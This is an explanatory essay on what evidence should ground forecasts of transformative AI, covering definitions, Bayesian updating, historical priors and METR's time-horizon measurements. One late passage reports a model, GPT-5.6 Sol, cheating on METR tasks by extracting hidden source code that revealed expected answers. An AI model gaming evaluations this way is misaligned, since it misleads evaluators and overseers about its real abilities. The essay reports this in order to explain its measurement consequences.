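# What evidence should ground forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

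## Stating the forecast and what would count as evidence for it

A forecast of transformative artificial intelligence states how likely it is that AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and by when. Government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories plan around such forecasts. Published dates range from the next few years to the next century, and nobody has a record of predicting this kind of event, because it has not happened yet. Forecasters support their dates with the history of earlier technologies, measured trends in what AI systems can do, projections of computing power, results from real workplaces, comparisons with human thinking, expert opinion, and written scenarios. What each kind of evidence contributes depends on exactly which event the forecaster means, and forecasters often use the same words for different events.

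### The event

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He roughly defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is that AI systems can do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that later becomes the main driver of such a transition. The second is that they can perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is that a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the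 transition directly.

Karnofsky meant the comparison with the industrial revolution literally. Open Philanthropy later found that most newcomers took the comparison to mean something milder, like the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion. To correct this impression, it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

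Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of an AI system to match humans across most cognitive work. Karnofsky cited a stricter definition, which requires the system to perform any intellectual task a human can. The definition of "high-level machine intelligence", the usual term in surveys of AI researchers, has also become stricter. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, required unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that did most jobs, such as accounting, nursing and lorry driving, only as well as the average worker would meet the older definition but not the newer one.

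Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than either term. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress enough to qualify, even if it remained poor at many things people do easily. Conversely, a laboratory could have a system that meets every definition of AGI but keep it private, and for the moment nothing outside the laboratory would change.

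So a forecast also has to say which stage it concerns. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguish the existence of a capability, its deployment, and the transformation of society. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include it. Society begins to change when productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states shift measurably as a result. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it. It reviews existing work and offers no date of its own.)

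The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the gaps will be as long for AI, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But rapid growth in a chatbot's users does not establish how soon AI will affect economic output, which is what the factory figure concerns.

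Karnofsky's two definitions fall at different points in these stages. The rough one requires the transition itself, whereas most of the detailed one requires only that AI systems be able to do certain work. Open Philanthropy adds a point that none of the three stages captures, when the outcome is more or less locked in. For example, the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been close to certain by 1810, although most of them still lay ahead. So when Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036, it did not necessarily expect the world to look transformed in that year.

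A usable forecast removes as much of this ambiguity as it can. For individual tasks, Grace and colleagues told respondents that "feasible" meant one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. For high-level machine intelligence, they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Readers who disagree with these choices still know what the resulting dates refer to.

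### From a date to a distribution

Forecasters call their view of when transformative AI will arrive a "timeline", which is misleading because a good one is a probability distribution. For every year *t*, it gives the probability *F*(*t*) that transformative AI has arrived by then. The median date is the year at which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. News reports tend to quote only the median, which leaves out most of the information in the distribution.

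Reporting a forecast as a single year can leave out important information, as the survey by Grace and colleagues shows. In the autumn of 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Someone who heard only "2047" would think of a problem for the next generation and miss the 10% chance within about four years of the survey, which might matter far more to someone responsible for public safety.

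Two forecasters can share a median year and still disagree about almost everything that matters for a decision. Suppose Anna and Ben both have a median of 2047. Anna puts the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2027 and 90% by 2070. Ben puts it at 1% by 2027 and 60% by 2100, because he thinks the whole approach may fail. An average of their two curves would describe neither forecaster's view, and the averaged curve of a large survey likewise mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people.

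The cumulative probability curve doesn't have to reach 100% at any date. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI* gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. If a forecaster gives "never" any probability, the forecast has no average date, though it may still have a median.

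Many published curves are also conditional. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. A war or a long halt to research would push the date back, and the 2047 figure doesn't account for either. The same survey put the full automation of all occupations at 2116, and much of the difference may come from how the questions were worded.

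### How far a piece of evidence should move the curve

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to transformative AI arriving within five years. Then an AI system passes a difficult new test. The forecaster judges that a pass had a 90% probability if transformative AI will arrive in that time, and a 60% probability if it won't.

Arrival is near in 200 of 1,000 imagined worlds that fit what the forecaster knew beforehand. The system passes in 180 of those 200 worlds and in 480 of the other 800. Arrival is therefore near in 180 of the 660 worlds where the system passes, so a pass raises the forecast from 20% to about 27%.

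Statisticians do the same calculation with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true, here 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is again a probability of 27%. How impressive the result looks does not enter the calculation. The table keeps the prior at 20% and changes only the probability of a pass if arrival is not near.

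| Chance of a pass if arrival is near | Chance of a pass if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | 71% |

A result that people expected whether or not arrival was near thus moves the forecast little, however hard the test was. In the original example, a failure would have been more informative than the pass. It would have cut the forecast from 20% to about 6%, because its probability was 0.1 if arrival was near and 0.4 if it was not. A forecaster who raises the estimate after every success has to be ready to lower it after failures, and to say beforehand by how much.

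The second column is hard to fill in because it requires imagining a world in which transformative AI is still decades off and guessing how AI systems would score there. If developers tune their models to a well-known test, or its questions leak into the training data, high scores become likely in that world too, and the ratio falls towards 1. Overlap between tests also weakens the evidence. Five independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise a forecast of 20% to about 66%, but five tests of much the same skill should raise it little more than one result would.

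### The charge against short timelines

In 2025 the cognitive scientist James Fodor criticised the view that human-level AI would arrive by 2030 or even 2027. This view was by then common among effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Fodor argued that the case for such dates depends heavily on science fiction scenarios and thought experiments. He had in mind works such as *AI 2027*, a narrative of very rapid progress. He wanted careful modelling, historical parallels and a detailed comparison between language models and human cognition.

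Fodor's worked example is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which draws on growth rates and test scores. In Fodor's summary, the paper holds that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year while the cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster, so research as a whole must speed up sharply once AI's share rivals the human one. Fodor called the comparison inapt because it counts every gain in computing power and efficiency as growth in AI labour but leaves out the better tools that human researchers get each year. He added that the growth rates behind the figure depend on one another, since investment in computing would probably slow if algorithms stopped improving. New technologies also tend to improve quickly at first and slowly later. The cost of sequencing genomes, for example, fell quickly and then more slowly.

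His other main objection was that he found no explanation in the paper of why rising benchmark scores should predict ability across the whole range of human cognition. As he read it, the paper forecasts that models will overtake the best human researchers in basically every important cognitive domain within five years, and supports this with rising scores on three benchmarks, which cover doctoral-level science questions, machine-learning engineering tasks and software repairs.

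Fodor accepts that the paper offers measurements but denies that they are enough to support its conclusion, so these objections have little to do with fiction. This is the stronger part of his case. In terms of likelihood ratios, he thinks the scores would have risen about as much if human-level AI were far away as if it were near. His examples of weak performance come from the models of early 2025 and date quickly, but his objection to the inference does not depend on them.

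Fin Moorhouse answered in the comments and began by agreeing that Fodor had, for the most part, represented the paper accurately. He conceded a good deal:

- Nobody can simply assume that the trends in scaling will continue. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of that February, had seemed disappointing, and short timelines looked less likely to him than they had six months or a year earlier.
- Benchmark scores do not necessarily carry over to real work. AI systems still lacked some abilities, such as reliably carrying out long tasks, and the practical knowledge of experts is scarce in the public text that models learn from.
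- The slowest step limits the whole. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work 1,000 times faster and cannot touch the rest, the researcher speeds up by no more than 25%.
- An explosion of progress driven by software alone was far from guaranteed. He put it at perhaps 40%.

He still argued that because the scaling trends had already held across many orders of magnitude, someone who knew nothing else should spread their estimate of where the trends would break across many more. He also still expected the best language models to do well on most of any long, varied list of cognitive tasks written by someone who didn't know the models' strengths. He did not respond to the remark about science fiction.

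Moorhouse also denied that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for AGI by 2030. He thought AGI unlikely by then if it means technology advancing ten times faster across the board, or machines outperforming every human at basically every cognitive skill. This is hard to reconcile with the five-year claim that Fodor attributed to the paper, and Moorhouse allowed that he and William MacAskill might have phrased something badly. Readers had some reason to infer a near date. The summary in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group behind the paper, says that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he took human-level AI within three or five years "really quite seriously". But people can take a possibility seriously and still think it improbable, and neither remark includes a probability.

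Fodor and Moorhouse were partly arguing about different claims. Fodor was disputing a date, while Moorhouse mostly wanted to defend the claim that if AI's contribution to research ever roughly matches the human contribution, technology and economic growth could accelerate a great deal. He called this plausible but not overwhelmingly likely. Evidence for his claim doesn't show when AI will reach that level, so a timeline needs separate evidence.

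### Who has to prove what

Fodor's criticism reflects a common intuition that a claim this large needs unusually good support. Karnofsky partly agreed in 2016, writing that forecasts of transformative AI should face a reasonably high burden of argument and that we should discount the views of enthusiastic researchers to some degree. But he rejected an extreme burden, because humanity has been through two transitions of this size within about 10,000 years and each arguably made another more likely.

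Karnofsky also cautioned that being unable to prove a probability is very low does not make it reasonably high. His own estimate, at least 10% within 20 years, had to come from an inquiry that could have ended differently, and he listed findings that would have lowered it, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems in AI. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would become competitive with ordinary meat over the same period. His inquiry was weak as public evidence because it consisted largely of undocumented conversations, many of them with three young researchers who were his friends. Karnofsky acknowledged that he could not expect to convince outsiders on that basis. They cannot judge how likely those researchers would have been to say the same things if transformative AI were far off.

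In the later essay, Karnofsky expressed the intuition as a probability. He suggested that when a claim strikes people as too wild, they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For example, a founder may say that her start-up will be the next Google, but hardly any start-ups become the next Google. That low rate gives a prior, a starting probability that further evidence may or may not overcome.

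The least favorable prior Karnofsky considered was for his claim of a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. There are very many centuries, so the starting probability for any one of them is tiny. Karnofsky replied that this century is visibly unusual, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and programmable computers are less than a hundred years old. He thought a fairer prior was about 1 in 1,000, and admitted that his own estimate was still roughly 100 times higher.

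Karnofsky also objected to demanding overwhelming proof of every claim that sounds wild, because people who really did live in the most important century would follow that rule and conclude that they did not. A sceptic can answer that the rule would work well for people in every other century. Karnofsky's reply rests on the stakes, which are a reason to prepare for an event but don't make it more probable.

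The choice of prior greatly affects how strong the evidence must be to support a forecast. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires evidence about AI with a combined likelihood ratio of about 176, far more than any single test result could supply. Karnofsky also cites an estimate of 8% by 2036, based on little more than how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI. Going from there to 10% requires a ratio of about 1.3, less than that of the unremarkable test result in the invented example. The forecasts concern somewhat different events, but that doesn't explain such a large gap between the ratios. Two people can interpret the same evidence in the same way and still reach very different forecasts if one bases the prior on a count of centuries and the other on a count of years of research.

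## Setting a starting probability from history

The 8% estimate that Karnofsky cited comes from Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which uses almost no information about AI systems. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Each year this person learns how much research effort and computing power went into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

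He used "AGI" to mean one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His estimate is therefore about when that capability will exist.

### From failed years to a probability

The calculation builds on a puzzle from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Someone who knows nothing else about the universe has seen the sun rise on each of *N* days and wants to know the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the chance is the same every day but unknown, and that before the first day every possible value is equally likely. His answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

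Davidson first applied Laplace's rule to years of AI research, counting each of the 64 years without AGI as a failure. This gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so a forecaster who starts from Laplace's rule will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

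Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's opening chance of 1/2 with a smaller one, 1/*k*. After *m* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*k* + *m*). The chance of failure in that year is (*k* + *m* − 1)/(*k* + *m*), in the year after it (*k* + *m*)/(*k* + *m* + 1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance that all of the next *n* years fail is then (*k* + *m* − 1)/(*k* + *m* + *n* − 1), and the chance of success at some point in those years is

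*n* / (*k* + *m* + *n* − 1).

Davidson's central value for *k* was 300, which implies an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years of research. After 70 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. With *k* = 100, it is 10/179, or 5.6%. Davidson's own calculation used 64 years without AGI and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, which gave 16/379, or 4.2%. The chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen since then only because six of those 16 years have passed without AGI.

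When *k* is 300, the 70 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. In this model, a long record of failure isn't enough to make AGI very unlikely soon, as people sometimes argue it is. A ten-year forecast of 1% has to come mainly from *k*, so the forecaster must have expected, before anyone started, that the work would probably take about a thousand years. The failures lower optimistic forecasts more. Even someone who had been almost certain of success in the first year could now give the next ten years no more than about 12%.

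The starting date has a fairly small effect on the estimate. Counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956 raises Davidson's figure from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 1650, when philosophers were starting to represent reasoning with symbols, lowers it to 2.3%. Even a start in 5000 BC gives about 3%, if each year is weighted by the technological progress made in it.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report, called the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" that anyone could assign a probability to. Davidson agreed that it is unrealistic to treat 1957 as a year in which someone might have built AGI, and he tested how much this assumption matters. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and gave both the same chance of success within 100 years. The stepwise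 model gives much lower chances at first, but after about 50 years the yearly chances in the two models are within a factor of two of each other.

This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. If three independent goals had all gone unmet for 64 years, even Laplace's generous rule would give less than a 1% chance of reaching all three by 2036. A forecaster who is confident that several unrelated breakthroughs are still missing should therefore choose a probability well below Davidson's, but that confidence has to come from evidence about AI.

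### Choosing the reference class

Choosing *k* takes the most work. Davidson looked for reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the development of AGI, and estimated the chance of success in the first year from each one. The table's last column uses the formula to convert those estimates into the probability of success in the next ten years, after 70 years of failure.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next ten years |
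|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% |

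The best data are on mathematical conjectures, the class that Davidson found least relevant. The research group AI Impacts studied how long mathematicians took to settle notable conjectures, and found that an open one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. But proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson thought the technologies in the first row were the most relevant, but he had only 11 examples of them, with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 were successes, so the list leaves out fields that never reached their goal. His cautious estimate tries to correct for this.

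People who see AGI as a different sort of goal will choose different reference classes. Reviewers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. They also suggested hard problems in business, and the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. A reader pointed out in a comment that the same prior should also work for mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. If the method made every ambitious technology likely within a few decades, it would predict far more technological revolutions than have occurred.

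Davidson included the second row of the table to guard against this. If researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies and we expect fewer than one of them to arrive in a decade, we can't give each a high chance. He would also give teleportation a much lower first-year chance than AGI, because no serious field has it as a central aim. And he would give it a higher chance of being impossible, since most experts think AGI is feasible in principle and humans show that general intelligence can exist.

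The probabilities in the table range from 0.3% to 7.8%, depending on the class. A forecaster who goes far below 0.3% has to explain why AI research should do so much worse than other serious scientific fields. A forecaster who counts in years needs evidence beyond the record of past attempts to go above 12%. These bounds are only as reliable as the judgement used to choose the classes, and Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak.

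### Counting researchers and computing power

AI research surely has a better chance of success in a year when thousands of people work on it than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. He used percentages because he didn't know even roughly how much work AGI would take, and because each extra year of research tends to add less than the one before.

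He assumed that the calendar-year estimate would be right for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers. At that rate, one calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would in a typical field. The 64 failed years then count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The formula gives 40/498, or 8%, about double the calendar-year figure.

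Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the most compute ever used to develop a single AI system as a trial. He expected the price of compute to fall a hundredfold by 2036. The largest training run had cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and he considered budgets of between $100 million and $100 billion for 2036. Together, these changes would multiply the compute by between about 2,000 and 2 million. His central estimate was then 15% by 2036. This estimate is higher partly because he gave half the weight to a later starting date, when enough compute to run a human brain first became affordable, and starting then excludes most of the failed trials.

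For his overall estimate, Davidson gave the versions based on years, researchers and compute an initial weight of 30% each and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from versions that had implied a higher probability of AGI by 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure ranged from 1% with more sceptical inputs to 18% with more optimistic ones.

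Davidson also calculated that the 8% falls to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. No system met his definition by then, so 4.6% is the better starting point now, though it still relies on his 2021 projections of research effort and compute. Raising 4.6% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, compared with 1.3 when starting from 8%.

### Growth, electricity and sudden jumps

Fodor wanted forecasts to draw on historical parallels, and economic growth has the longest record. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the current rate. The history of growth is therefore relevant to forecasting when AI will change society.

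In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model to estimates of world output over many millennia. In the model, the growth rate tends to rise as the economy gets larger, with some random variation. Output that grows this way can become infinite in a finite time. If output took 100 years to double, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 200 years. Such an explosion is almost inevitable in Roodman's model, with a median date of 2047. He called this inevitability implausible and noted that output would stay finite if the model included natural resources, in which case explosive growth could lead to a collapse.

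The model fits recent history less well. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observed that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. His explanation is that growth accelerated for most of history because greater output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then birth rates fell as countries grew richer, and extra output stopped producing extra people. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson argued that models based on this explanation predict the lack of acceleration since 1880.

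If this explanation is right, growth will explode only if something restores the link between output and ideas. AI that could replace human researchers might do so, because a richer economy could pay for more of it. In that case, Roodman's date of 2047 isn't independent evidence about when such AI will arrive, because growth would return to his curve only after AI, or something with a similar effect, had arrived. The growth record is better evidence that a large acceleration is possible than that it will come by a particular date. Karnofsky used it in much the same way, and said that the lack of any recent acceleration made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

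In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. The history of electricity is central to their argument because it shows a long delay between a working technology and its effects. According to one summary of the paper, electric motors date from the 1880s, but factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. Steam-powered factories had run their machines from one large engine, through shafts and belts. Owners gained little by replacing that engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

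Electric motors worked long before factories benefited from them, so this parallel is evidence about how long AGI would take to be deployed and to transform society, not about when it will exist. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035, and thinks productivity gains will follow about 40 years later, as they did after the first electric motors, would expect those gains around 2075.

One technology is weak evidence for that delay. The blogger oliviahelens objected in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that wouldn't show AI belongs with earlier technologies. The delay might also be shorter because AI that can do virtually any cognitive task could do much of the redesigning that people had to do for factories. Firms still have to fit weaker systems into their work themselves, much as factory owners did with motors.

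A third parallel is the sudden jump, in which a technology moves far ahead of its previous trend. AI Impacts has also collected cases of this. Nuclear weapons, for example, had thousands of times more explosive power per kilogram than earlier bombs. The frequency of such jumps matters for forecasting when a capability will exist, because simply extending a trend assumes there won't be one. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of jumping decades ahead. The chance of a jump in the next ten years would be about 1%. That would hardly change the median date, but it could matter a great deal to a forecaster who otherwise gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving in those ten years.

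A fair count is hard to make because people remember the jumps and forget the technologies that improved smoothly. Researchers would need to choose the technologies without knowing which of them had jumped. The result also depends on what they measure, since a bomb may be a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but a much smaller one per dollar.

### What later evidence does to the prior

Moderately strong evidence can raise a prior of a few per cent substantially. Suppose that everything we know about AI systems has a combined likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of AGI within ten years. The forecast would then rise from 7.8% to 46% with *k* = 50, from 2.6% to 21% with *k* = 300, and from 0.3% to 3% with *k* = 3,000. At a ratio of 100, the three forecasts would be 89%, 73% and 25%, so the most sceptical forecaster would still think AGI unlikely within ten years but could no longer call the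 chance negligible.

Davidson accepted that other evidence can make a prior of this kind almost irrelevant. For example, once Apple has announced the date of the next iPhone, nobody needs the history of phone releases to predict it. He also deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, which some forecasters consider the most important evidence. His formula counts the years from 2021 to 2025 as five more failures, however much AI systems improved in that time. A forecaster who has good measurements of that improvement should give them far more weight than the choice between *k* = 100 and *k* = 300.

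Forecasters must not count the same evidence twice, however. The 15% that Davidson got by counting compute already includes the growth he expected in training runs. A forecaster who starts from that figure should not raise it just because training runs have grown as expected.

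## Extrapolating a measured trend

Forecasters most often extrapolate AI progress from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests new AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, tests which of those tasks a model can complete, and expresses the model's ability as a length of human working time, called its time horizon. Between 2019 and early 2026, the time horizons of the best models grew from two seconds to about twelve hours. A forecaster who expects this growth to continue can calculate when the horizon will reach a month or a year, but the answer can differ by years depending on which measurements and which curve the forecaster chooses.

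### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, given only examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

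METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no usable times for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR summarises the decline by fitting a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results:

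*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and METR fits *h* and β to each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has an *h* of two hours and a β of 1. According to the curve, it completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

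METR explains on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often mistake the horizon for how long a model can work on its own. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR once put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

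The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), and the 80% horizon every 204 days. They trusted this rate more than any particular model's horizon, because a set of tasks that suits AI raises every model's horizon together and leaves the slope about the same.

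### Horizons and doubling times in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and measured 14 models again.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
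| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line begins. It is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the horizon grows about 4-fold, 7-fold or 17-fold in a year. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, it was 165 days with the old tasks, compared with 131 days with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper.

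The fastest rate describes how companies build models now, so a forecaster might prefer it, but it comes from fewer models over a shorter period. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar speed-up in 2024 and early 2025 and had little confidence in it because they had only seven leading models from those years.

### Too few long tasks

METR measures the newest models least well. Of the 228 tasks in its test set, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. No task takes longer than 30 hours. In February, METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated.

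As models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure, their estimated horizons depend more on statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty therefore lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and it changed those of earlier models less.

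METR then tried other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6, the best model it had measured at the time:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a handful of tasks can matter.
- METR replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and the horizon fell to 9 hours. A better record produced a lower horizon because those few failures had been flattening the whole curve.
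- Allowing for errors in the task lengths reduced the horizon by perhaps 25–40%. When researchers estimate a length, they come within a factor of four of the true value about 80% of the time, and the longest tasks on such a list are probably there partly because someone overestimated them.

Most of these results stayed inside the very wide confidence interval. One of the original paper's main authors had already warned in a January note that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

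In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure in June, because METR (2026) detected it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

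From 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of how to score cheating changes the measured horizon by the equivalent of about 18 months of progress.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next set of measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

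This affects how far a forecaster can extrapolate the older trend. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real, but notes that every task in the original set could be scored automatically. Developers can train models most easily on such tasks. The trend is evidence about how AI will perform on future tasks of the same kind. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research.

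### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will have a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so the calculation starts there. The horizon has to grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings. The last column counts from May 2026, when METR added its first model at or above the 16-hour limit.

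| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 20 months | January 2028 |
| 4 months (a common figure in recent press reports) | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 7 months (models since 2019) | 49 months | June 2030 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's line to the same 2,000 hours and also leaves out every model above 16 hours. Its range of dates comes from refitting the line 10,000 times with different samples of models, so the range reflects uncertainty about which models are in the data but not uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper's dates are conditional on the trend continuing, and it does not forecast that the trend will continue.

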